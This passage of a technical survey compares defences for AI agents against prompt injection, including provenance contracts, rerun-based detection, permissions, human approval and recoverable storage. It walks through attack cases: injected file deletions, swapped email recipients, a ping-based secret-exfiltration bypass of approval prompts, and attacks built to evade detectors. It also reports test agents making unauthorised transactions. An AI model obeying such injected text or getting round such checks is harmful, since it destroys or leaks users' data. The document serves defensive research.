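Here $\mathcal{O}(v)$ is the set of sources that contributed to the value, $\tau(v)$ is its trust level, and $\mathcal{B}(v)$ is a set of obligations, or checks that it still has to pass. When the agent combines values $x$ and $y$ into a new value $v$, PACT works out the new tag from theirs:

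$$\mathcal{O}(v) = \mathcal{O}(x) \cup \mathcal{O}(y), \qquad \tau(v) = \min(\tau(x), \tau(y)), \qquad \mathcal{B}(v) = \mathcal{B}(x) \cup \mathcal{B}(y)$$

The result keeps all the sources and obligations and takes the lower trust level, so ordinary processing can never make a value more trusted.

An argument's list of sources can show an untrusted origin that its trust level hides. Suppose the agent passes a web page through an internal summarising tool. The summary may come back as TOOL_OUTPUT, one level above the page itself, but its sources still include the web fetch. A contract can forbid that source for a particular argument, so an attacker can't avoid the restriction by sending text through another tool. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

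Before a tool runs, PACT goes through its arguments one at a time:

1. It looks up the argument's role, the minimum trust $\tau_i^{\min}$ and the set of forbidden sources $F_i$.
2. It checks that $\tau(v_i) \geq \tau_i^{\min}$, that $\mathcal{O}(v_i)$ and $F_i$ have no source in common, and that no obligations remain.
3. If a check fails, it looks for a trusted procedure that the contract allows for that failure and that role, which could be a confirmation from the user. A successful procedure issues a certificate that is valid only for that role and leaves the original sources on record.
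4. If there is no such procedure, it blocks the whole call.
5. If every argument passes, it runs the tool and labels the output.

In the example, the recipient is a target with USER trust and the body is content with EXTERNAL trust, so the email goes out. If an instruction on the page changes the recipient to the attacker's address, the recipient has only EXTERNAL trust, so PACT blocks the call at step 4.

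### Why one verdict on the whole call must err

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor can't handle this example if it reduces a call to a single question about trust. They define a flat monitor as one that labels each tool as high-risk or low-risk. It blocks a call to a high-risk tool if any argument falls below a threshold $\tau_{\text{High}}$, which is the same as blocking when

$$\min_i \tau(v_i) < \tau_{\text{High}}$$

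The proof compares two calls to the same email tool.

| Call | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Lowest trust in the call | Does the user want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | User | Web page | EXTERNAL | Yes |
| $A_1$ | Web page | Web page | EXTERNAL | No |

Both calls use the same tool and have the same lowest trust level, so the flat monitor treats them the same way. If it blocks them, the user doesn't get the email she asked for, and if it allows them, the attacker receives it. PACT handles both correctly because it applies a different threshold to each argument.

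This is the argument that showed why the kernel must err on cases 1 and 2, with the lowest trust level in place of the observation $o$. The two errors again sum to 1. But here the missing information was available until the flat monitor discarded it by taking the minimum.

The theorem states only that such pairs of calls exist. It doesn't apply to a policy that examines arguments separately. A flat monitor also works well for tasks where the user supplies every argument.

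Contracts can also be more or less detailed. In tests with correct labels, a contract that treated every call as a single unit allowed 8.3% of the legitimate actions. One threshold for all of a tool's arguments raised this to 58.3%, and separate roles raised it to 100%. PACT blocked every attack at every level of detail, so the extra detail only reduced mistaken blocks.

### A file path and its contents

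The same check works for files. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a summary of a web page to `reports/2026/notes.md`, and the agent has a `write_file` tool with the arguments `path`, `content` and `overwrite`. The path is a target and comes from the user's message. The summary is content, so it may come from the page. If an instruction on the page tells the agent to save the summary over `reports/2025/accounts.csv` instead, that path has EXTERNAL trust and PACT blocks the write.

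The only argument to `delete_file` is the path. PACT allows the deletion in case 1, where the user typed `reports/2025`, and blocks the deletions in cases 2 and 4, where the path came from a web page. In case 3, PACT allows the agent to delete `reports/2025`, which the user named, but not `reports/2026`, because that path came from a file the agent opened.

However, a small change to case 2 defeats the check. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the files in `reports/2025`, and one of those files contains an instruction to delete the folder. PACT's automatic labelling first looks for exact matches with the user's words. The path in the injected call matches the one in her message, so it gets USER trust and PACT allows the deletion, even though she named the folder only as something to read.

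Fan and colleagues use the term "tool-selection attack" for cases where the model runs a dangerous tool with trusted values, and they say PACT's guarantee does not cover them. Stopping these attacks requires a record of which operations the user asked for, such as the list of action types in Zhu and Wang's intent certificates.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful file contents. If the user asks the agent to fix `login.py` using a stranger's bug report, the path comes from her, and the report may influence the new code. PACT would allow code that accepts any password, because file contents have the content role.

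The default rule can also block deletions the user wants. If she asks the agent to delete the oldest folder in `reports`, the agent has to list the folders to find its name. A name from that listing has at most TOOL_OUTPUT trust, which is below the USER level that a target needs. To allow the deletion, the contract would have to lower the requirement for this tool or provide a trusted procedure, such as software that checks the dates itself.

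### How well PACT performed

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on 17 diagnostic scenarios involving email, files, code, calendars and similar tools. They supplied the correct label for every value, so labelling mistakes could not affect the results. Judging by the error counts, nine scenarios were legitimate actions and eight were attacks.

| Defence | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks blocked |
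|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| FIDES | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | 33.3% | 100% |
| PACT | 100% | 100% |

PACT's perfect score is unsurprising because the scenarios test exactly the distinction its contracts encode. The scores for FIDES and CaMeL come from the researchers' own reimplementations of the two mechanisms, without the rest of either system. These scores illustrate the drawback of judging whole calls but are poor evidence of how the original systems would perform.

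The second test used AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks, 27 injected ones and five models. This time PACT wrote its own contracts and inferred its own labels. The next table gives the results for the three models Fan and colleagues describe as the strongest.

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Injected tasks that failed with no defence | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
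| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's, and neither let an attack through. The test is better evidence about task completion than about security, because the attacks were weak and few. Across all five models, undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 injected tasks, so PACT could improve on them by three tasks at most. If the 27 tasks were a random sample of attacks, blocking all of them would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence.

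The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the other two models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. The text reports 96.3% security for PACT on both, while the results table shows 100%, a difference of one injected task. A separate comparison supports the text, listing PACT at 96.3% security and 18.6% of tasks completed, the same task score as Qwen-turbo's.

Other researchers have also found that CaMeL stops agents from completing many ordinary tasks, though how many depends on the model. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) reports that when AgentDojo was run without attacks, CaMeL reduced task completion from 72.5% to 40.9% with GPT-4o-mini and from 87.7% to 71.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

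PACT's main practical weakness is how it labels arguments. To find where an argument came from, it searches earlier messages and tool outputs for an exact match, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. If it finds neither, it treats authority-bearing arguments as low-trust and uses a language model to label the rest. On 20 real tools that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right source to 77.4%.

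Some wrong labels do more harm than others. In a controlled test, PACT still blocked 94.5% of attacks when Fan and colleagues assigned random roles to 10% of arguments, but only 40% when they labelled every target as content. They identify excessive trust in a tool's output as the most important remaining error, because every later check relies on the label given to that output. For instance, a developer who marks an email reader's results as internal gives strangers' messages more trust than they deserve.

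The check itself takes less than 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes.

### Tracking more than the source

Three other systems from 2026 use the source of a value together with other information. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents SARA, which tracks actions proposed in outside text. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the routes by which untrusted data can reach a harmful effect. Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry compares the sources in each run with those in earlier runs.

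| System | What it tracks | Where the record comes from | When it allows a risky call |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | The source of each argument | Text matching, then a language model | Every argument is trusted enough for its role |
| SARA | Actions proposed by outside text, and results of earlier permitted calls | A model that reads each tool result in isolation, and a log of calls | The request, the earlier calls and each argument support it |
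| PACE | Routes from untrusted or secret data to an effect, and the effects that the user authorised | A graph of calls and values, and the user's request | The effects are authorised, and in the stricter version no unsafe route remains |
| Agent-Sentry | The source of each argument and the order of calls | Reports by the agent's own model, partly checked by software | The pattern resembles legitimate runs, or a later check approves it |

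SARA distinguishes a value that merely appears in outside text from one that appears there as part of an instruction to the agent. If `reports/2026` appears in a list of folders, SARA treats it as ordinary data. If a file contains the line "delete `reports/2026` too", SARA records that the path came from a deletion instruction in outside text, and it keeps that record even if the same path later appears in a harmless folder listing. The agent can then delete the folder only if the user's own request supports it.

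With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SARA reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 15.8% to 0.06%. Removing its record of proposed actions raised that to 3.4%. When there were no attacks, task completion fell from 72.5% to 66.7% with SARA, a much smaller drop than CaMeL caused in the same tests. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

PACE draws a graph of how data moves between calls and looks for the lowest-weight set of links to cut so that no untrusted data reaches a harmful effect. A separate check compares a call's effects with what the user's request authorises. Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a subset of AgentDojo. With no defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of tasks. Each part stopped every attack, but task completion fell to 13.6% with the graph and 64.6% with the authorisation check.

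On AgentDyn, PACE proposed cuts for 5,842 of 6,647 calls, which in practice meant blocking them outright. This is strong evidence that influence alone is a poor reason to block a call, since legitimate work routinely depends on outside data. The authorisation check then restored some of the blocked calls. Restoring a call also restores the unsafe route, so Li and colleagues' proof that no such route remains applies to a stricter version of PACE than the one they tested.

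Agent-Sentry learns what legitimate runs look like. A classifier examines the order of tool calls and the source of each argument, then marks each call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the system checks whether sensitive values such as recipients are familiar and come from a trusted source. A language model judges any calls that are still ambiguous after this check.

Sequeira and Iqbal use the address lily.white@gmail.com to show why a list of approved values isn't enough. In some AgentDojo tasks the user wants to email Lily, and in others an attacker wants the agent to email her. A list must either allow her address in both cases or block it in both. Agent-Sentry also records whether the address came from the user or from a document, and the judge then looks for a request to email anyone.

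In the paper's headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs, but Sequeira and Iqbal had fitted that version to the same runs they tested it on. On runs not used for fitting, the rule-based version blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%, and a version with a trained classifier blocked 91.2% and allowed 69.1%.

The agent's model also reports the source of each argument, so hostile text that misleads the model may corrupt this record too. Agent-Sentry checks whether each value appears in the text of its claimed source, which catches some false reports. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

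### Running the agent again

A label records where a value came from, but not whether the agent would have acted without the outside text. MELON and AgentSentry test this by rerunning the agent in an altered context. AgentSentry (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is unrelated to Agent-Sentry.

MELON removes only the user's task and stops the run if a similar call reappears. AgentSentry varies both the user's request and the tool results, which gives four runs. None of them carries out any action. In two runs, a fixed probe replaces the request and asks whether the text from the tools is trying to control the agent. AgentSentry cuts the passages that the probe identifies and then repeats both runs with the cleaned text. In case 2, the results should look like this:

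| | Page as fetched | Page without the suspect passage |
|---|---|---|
| User's request for a summary | Agent proposes to delete `reports/2025` | Agent writes the summary |
| Probe | Probe finds an instruction to delete `reports/2025` | Probe finds nothing |

Let $\hat{p}(a)$ be the fraction of runs under one condition that produce action $a$. The main score compares the two runs in the top row:

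$$S^L = \hat{p}_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{cleaned}}(a)$$

With one run per condition, the deletion scores $1 - 0 = 1$. A second score makes the same comparison for the action the probe found in the bottom row. If both scores are positive, AgentSentry discards the deletion and continues from the cleaned page, so the user still gets her summary. In case 1 there is no suspect passage to remove, and the deletion goes ahead.

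An injected instruction may not affect the agent's actions right away. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a lunch event added to her calendar. An existing event contained an instruction to read her unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The probe found the instruction at once, but AgentSentry allowed the agent's first two proposals, to look up a contact and create the event, because the agent still made them when it ran with the cleaned text. AgentSentry intervened at the third proposal, to read the unread email, because the agent didn't make it with the cleaned text.

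Zhang and colleagues report no successful attacks against AgentSentry in 949 attempts on each of three models. With GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 74.1% of the users' tasks with AgentSentry, 50.4% with no defence and 30.3% with MELON. Much of AgentSentry's advantage comes from continuing the task after an alarm. On a set of office tasks with Qwen3-Max, a version that stopped the run instead also blocked every attack, but completion under attack fell from 92.3% to 55.4%. AgentSentry's extra runs increased the average time for a task without an attack from 17 seconds to 38.

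AgentSentry failed in some harder tests. In 96 long tasks where the hostile text took effect only after several steps, 11 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry, and 2 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent got past the defence. Both presented a false recipient as plausible information, with no instruction for the probe to find.

### When the user delegates the choice

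Case 5 has the same difficulty. Ticket 41 names `reports/2026` both in the version where the colleague wrote that and in the version where an attacker changed the year. A correct label on the path gives the same source in each:

$$\pi(\texttt{reports/2026}) = \langle \{\text{ticket 41}\}, \text{EXTERNAL}, \emptyset \rangle$$

PACT's default rule for targets blocks both deletions, so the user's delegation has no effect. If the developer lowers the requirement so that tickets can supply paths, PACT allows both deletions. The label is already correct, so making labels more accurate wouldn't help.

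Rerunning the agent doesn't distinguish the two versions either. If AgentSentry's probe classifies the ticket as an attempt to control the agent, the cleaning step removes the instruction whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it. If the probe classifies the ticket as an ordinary procedure, both deletions go ahead. SARA's threat model excludes requests to carry out whatever instructions an outside text contains, but it covers narrower requests in which the user has fixed the operation and its limits and the text supplies a detail.

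Agent-Sentry leaves such cases to its judge. In Sequeira and Iqbal's example, a user asks the agent to "pay the bill from bills.txt", and the file contains an account number the system has never seen. The judge allows a value that appears in the normal content of a bill and blocks one that comes from an inserted command, such as a line telling the agent to use another account. They concede that a convincing fake invoice would defeat this test. The test works even less well for case 5, because tickets normally contain commands.

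Delegation also reduced Agent-Sentry's accuracy on legitimate work. Sequeira and Iqbal trained it on a collection in which users typically named at least one sensitive value, then tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, where users left the agent to find those values in documents. The version with the trained classifier allowed 64.4% of legitimate runs, down from 96.4%. They attribute the drop partly to delegation and partly to unfamiliar sequences of tool calls.

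With a reliable edit history, the system could label the path with the person who last changed it, which would distinguish the two versions. But the agent would still need a rule about whose instructions to follow. Suppose the history confirms that the colleague wrote the whole ticket, including an instruction to delete `reports/2025` and the user's photographs. The user did tell the agent to follow the ticket, but the label doesn't show whether she meant to let her colleague decide what happens to her photographs.

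## What each layer of defence contributes

Every control described so far lets some injected writes through. Security engineers usually combine several imperfect controls so that an attack has to get past all of them, an approach called defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the controls miss the same attacks.

### Why protection doesn't simply multiply

Suppose that three controls each miss 10% of injected actions. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one control doesn't make a miss by another more likely, all three will miss

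$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of the actions. But if all three miss the same 10%, the combination still misses 10%, and the second and third controls add nothing. Let $M_i$ be the event that control $i$ misses an action. Then in general

$$\Pr(M_1 \cap M_2 \cap M_3) = \Pr(M_1)\,\Pr(M_2 \mid M_1)\,\Pr(M_3 \mid M_1 \cap M_2)$$

A second control is useful to the extent that it blocks harmful actions the first one allowed. File permissions, an API gateway and a firewall tend to miss the same harmful actions, because they all check who is asking, for what, and where the request is going. If a user's account may delete `reports/2025`, her token probably permits it too, and the firewall already allows connections to the service.

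A miss rate also depends on which attacks the test included. A control might miss only 10% because 90% of the injected actions in the test were outside the agent's scope. An attacker who knows this can request only actions within scope, and all three controls will then miss every one.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide from the security company Sophos, recommends seven measures for companies that deploy agents, but several of them don't stop an agent from misusing access it has been given. Sandboxing doesn't prevent misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. Storing keys where the agent can't read them doesn't help if another program will use them on its behalf. Endpoint detection, which monitors computers for malicious behaviour, wouldn't flag `rm -rf` on the wrong directory, because it "sees execution, not intent". Each measure stops other attacks, but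 a company could adopt all three and still lose a folder that the agent was allowed to delete.

A control that uses different information can add much more. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. In the first column of figures, permissions stop 70 of the 100 injected actions because they are outside the agent's scope. A provenance check then stops 24 of the other 30 because their paths or recipients came from a web page. Recoverable storage undoes 5 of the remaining 6, so one action does lasting damage.

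| Stage | 70 of 100 actions outside the scope | All 100 actions within the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Injected actions | 100 | 100 |
| Left after permissions | 30 | 100 |
| Left after the provenance check | 6 | 20 |
| Left after recovery | 1 | About 3 |

If the developer had added a firewall instead of the provenance check, and it had stopped the same 70 actions as permissions, 30 would have reached the recovery stage. The last column covers an attacker who avoids out-of-scope actions, assuming the other two layers stop the same share as before. Permissions then stop nothing, and about three times as many actions do lasting damage.

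Real attacks also differ in which controls could have stopped them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. All eleven involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't, and six also involved excessive privileges, so tighter permissions would have addressed at most six. The researchers chose these attacks as examples, and many of them steal data, so the proportions may differ for deletions.

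### Comparing the layers

The next table compares eight layers on the five cases. It assumes that action checks have access to the user's message and that task limits name individual folders. The network row also assumes that the reports are on an online service.

| Layer | What it observes | 1. Requested deletion | 2. Injected deletion during a summary | 3. Injection adds `reports/2026` | 4. Injected deletion of a system file | 5. Deletion that a ticket describes |
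|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model resistance | The whole context, including the hostile text | Deletes | Usually ignores the injection | Usually keeps the 2026 folder | Usually ignores the injection | Probably follows either version |
| Permissions | User, path, operation | Allow | Allow | Allow both | Deny | Allow, if the path is in `reports` |
| Network limits | Destination, and sometimes method and path | Allow | Allow | Allow both | Not involved, because the file is local | Allow |
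| Task-limited authority | The operations and objects the task needs | Allow | Deny | Deny for 2026 | Deny | Depends on who sets the limit, and when |
| Action check | The proposed call and the user's request | Allow | Deny | Deny for 2026 | Deny | Unclear, so suspend or ask |
| Provenance | The source of each argument | Allow | Deny | Deny for 2026 | Deny | Same answer for both versions |
| Human approval | The prompt, and what the user wants | Approve | Refuse, if she reads it | Refuse 2026, if she notices | Refuse, if she reads it | She may not know the right path |
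| Recovery | Changes to stored data | Keeps a copy for a time | Restores the folder | Restores the 2026 folder | Restores the file, if backed up | Restores the folder, if someone notices |

In cases 1 to 3, permissions and network limits produce the same results, so using both adds little. Task limits, action checks and provenance all stop the injected deletions in cases 2 to 4, but they can fail for different reasons. A model may set the task limit too broadly, while a provenance system may record the wrong source for a value. Combining these two defences therefore helps, unless one mistake affects both. For example, if the attacker's text gets into the user's recorded request, it can widen the task limit and make the attacker's path look like the user's.

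### How well the newest models resist injection

The model has improved more than any other layer. Developers now report its resistance to prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Several use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which tests whether hostile text in documents, code or web pages can redirect an agent. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeded.

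| Model | Who reported the result | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

Anthropic's figures come from its Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, two months before the card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2. The two companies report different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable.

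Gray Swan now publishes results that don't depend on the developers' reporting. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's close behind. Models with openly published weights were generally more vulnerable. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists one of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64.7%. A company that switches to such a model to save money may therefore lose much of this layer's protection.

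Astra's benchmark contained 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, with goals that included destroying data. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI trained Astra against an attacker of this kind, so the score may overstate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks. Direct attacks are easier to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

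*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Some older tests have also become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests.

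For agents that browse the web, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, the result behind The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with it at 95% confidence. Real attackers can also study a particular agent and design new attacks for it.

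Such adaptive attacks have often defeated defences that did well on fixed tests. McKerchar cites a study in which human attackers eventually got past all twelve of the published defences tested. That study predates the newest models, so it doesn't show how they would perform.

Combining model resistance with other safeguards may reduce the rate further. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that layering three defences in Claude Code brings the success rate to "~0". They are the model's own alignment, detectors for prompt injection, and Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. This is Anthropic's claim about its own product, and it doesn't cover case 5, where the injected text is an ordinary-looking ticket that the user told the agent to follow.

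### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2\%$, this reaches 50% after about 346 attempts. The measured rates rise more slowly, as these results for Anthropic's models show.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
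|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The difference probably arises because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on the same scenario tend to fail together. This correlation between failed attacks helps the defender, unlike correlation between defence layers, which leads several layers to miss the same action.

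The setting also matters a great deal. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts without added safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

An attacker can also reach many agents with one page. If 10,000 agents read it and each follows its instruction with probability 0.2%, about 20 will follow it, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly point out that if a model used as a security monitor is 99% reliable, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. A file permission has no such error rate, so it blocks the deletion of `/etc/hosts` in case 4 however many times the attacker tries.

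### Asking a person

Human approval draws on the user's knowledge of what she wants, but it works only if the system asks her about the action and describes it clearly, and she thinks before answering.

The more often a system asks a user to approve deletions, the less likely she is to consider each one carefully. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 2 of 1,000 deletion requests were injected. A user who approved all of them without reading would be right 998 times, so experience would give her little reason to keep reading. If she read only one prompt in five and approved the rest, she would approve about 80% of the injected deletions. If the system instead asked her about only 20 unusual deletions, including both injected ones, one prompt in ten would be an attack, and she would have far more reason to pay attention.

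McKerchar writes that people "rubber-stamp when asked too often" and recommends automatically approving safe, frequent actions while asking about rare, irreversible ones. He presents this approval fatigue as a known problem and doesn't measure how quickly attention falls or how many prompts a person can handle.

Users can also misunderstand what they are approving. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies human error as a factor in two of its eleven attacks. Approval prompts may not cover every dangerous action. Claude Code used to ask for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. A hostile instruction in a code file told the agent to read secrets and put them in the name of the computer to ping. Looking up that name sent the secrets to the attacker's server without the user being asked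 for approval.

McKerchar recommends cryptographic approval, such as a fingerprint that unlocks a key for one specific request. This prevents a compromised agent from faking the user's approval or reusing an old one, but the user can still touch the sensor without reading the request.

OpenAI measured the effect of giving some agents a confirmation policy, which told them when to pause for the user's approval. The test placed agents in realistic email, sales and project-management software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. These conditions encourage mistakes in general, so the results don't show how often prompt injection succeeds.

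| Unwanted outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes. If it had removed the same share of Astra's, the overall rate would have fallen from 3.4% to about 1.4%, but it fell only to 3.0%. The better model and the policy apparently prevented many of the same mistakes, so their benefits didn't multiply. This is an imperfect test of independent layers, because the model has to follow the policy. The test also measured what the agents did, not how carefully real people would answer their questions.

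### Making writes reversible

Recovery works without identifying the injection, because the storage system keeps the old data after every deletion. Companies can do this in several ways:

- **Snapshots** record the state of a disk or database at a particular time. After a bad deletion, the user returns to the last snapshot, but loses any work done since then unless another copy exists.
- **Versioned storage** keeps the old version of a file when a program overwrites or deletes it. This can also repair a file that an agent has changed instead of deleting.
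- **Delayed deletion** hides the data at once but removes it only after a waiting period, as Railway's API now does after the PocketOS incident.
- **Backups under separate credentials** sit in an account that the agent has no permission to change.

The last measure addresses a weakness of the others. If the agent's credentials can delete snapshots, remove old versions or cancel the waiting period, an attacker can tell the agent to do that as well. Copies on the same volume may also disappear with the original, as PocketOS's ordinary backups did. If a service limits how many old versions of a file it keeps, say to the last ten, an agent can push out the good one by overwriting the file repeatedly.

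Ordinary permissions are well suited to protecting backups, because the rule "the agent may never change the backups" doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

Someone also has to notice the damage in time. With a 48-hour waiting period before permanent deletion, a folder deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday is gone by 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Small changes are harder to notice than missing folders. If an injected instruction alters one figure in `accounts.csv`, the error may go unnoticed for months, and by then every recent backup contains it.

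The earlier cost example shows how reliable recovery has to be. There, allowing all deletions was better than blocking them only if each harmful one cost less than 499 units. Suppose that a permanent loss costs 5,000 units and a successful restoration costs 30. If recovery works with probability $s$, the expected cost of a harmful deletion is

$$30s + 5{,}000(1-s)$$

This falls below 499 only when $s$ is above about 91%. At the success rate of five in six from the illustration with 100 injected actions, the loss would be about 858 units, so blocking all deletions would still result in a smaller loss than allowing them. This defence therefore includes regularly testing whether backups restore.

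Recovery can restore a deleted report, but it can't undo effects outside the storage system, such as a stranger having read an email. For tool calls that can't be cancelled, Sharma and Shah propose recording a compensating action, such as requesting a refund for a payment, or a limited plan for repairing the damage. Such an action may reduce the loss without restoring the earlier state.

Holding a write until someone reviews it can prevent some of these effects. McKerchar suggests that agents propose changes to their own tools and permissions as pull requests, which programmers use to review each other's code. A change takes effect only after a person merges it into the main version. An agent could likewise work on a copy of the user's reports and show her a list of deleted and changed files at the end. Reviewing all the changes once may take less attention than answering a prompt for every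 action, though she could miss one bad change in a long list.

### Keeping untrusted reading apart from write access

Denying write access to any agent that reads untrusted text also protects data without detecting the attack. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a well-known version of this idea, an agent should have at most two of three properties, which McKerchar words as "processing untrusted inputs", "accessing sensitive systems" and "changing state externally".

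In case 2, the agent reads an untrusted web page. If it also has access to the user's private reports, the rule forbids it from changing anything, so the injected deletion fails. The user can start a separate session with write access when she wants to delete the folder herself.

The rule protects ordinary files less well if a company interprets "sensitive" narrowly. If nobody counts holiday photographs as sensitive, an agent that reads web pages and can delete the photographs has only two of the properties, but an injection could still make it delete them. To prevent unwanted writes, a company should treat any data whose loss would matter as sensitive, even if it isn't secret.

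Separate sessions also need separate information, because a hostile instruction can pass from one session to the next inside a summary that the first writes and the second reads. McKerchar describes four levels of this problem. An injection may affect only the current session, persist in the agent's memory, reach another agent through a message, or spread through a database that many agents share. He recommends treating each write to memory as a security event, because a poisoned entry can influence every later session that starts with the same memory.

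Many useful tasks, such as fixing a bug that a stranger reported, need all three properties. McKerchar observes that companies' trials have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful. Tasks that need all three properties can still be safer if the agent changes only a copy and a person reviews the result. Designs that split reading and acting between two models could reduce the loss further, but McKerchar found that none of the main coding agents had adopted CaMeL or the earlier two-model pattern.

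### Official guidance

Public bodies also advise companies to plan for injections that succeed, although they emphasise different measures. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. It warns that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. The NCSC recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what a misled model can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

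OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives developers a more detailed checklist in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). The checklist includes minimal privileges, filters on input and output, clear marking of outside content, tests with simulated attacks, and human approval for high-risk actions. OWASP also advises that the systems receiving an agent's requests should authorise them, rather than leaving the decision to the model. This is sound advice for actions outside the agent's scope, but it doesn't by itself stop the injected deletion in case 2.

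NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is more descriptive, and classifies attacks and known defences. It suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. Its examples include using several models with different permissions and letting a model reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. Both are close to the designs that separate reading from acting. OWASP gives more weight to human approval, and the NCSC is the most direct about when not to use a language model.
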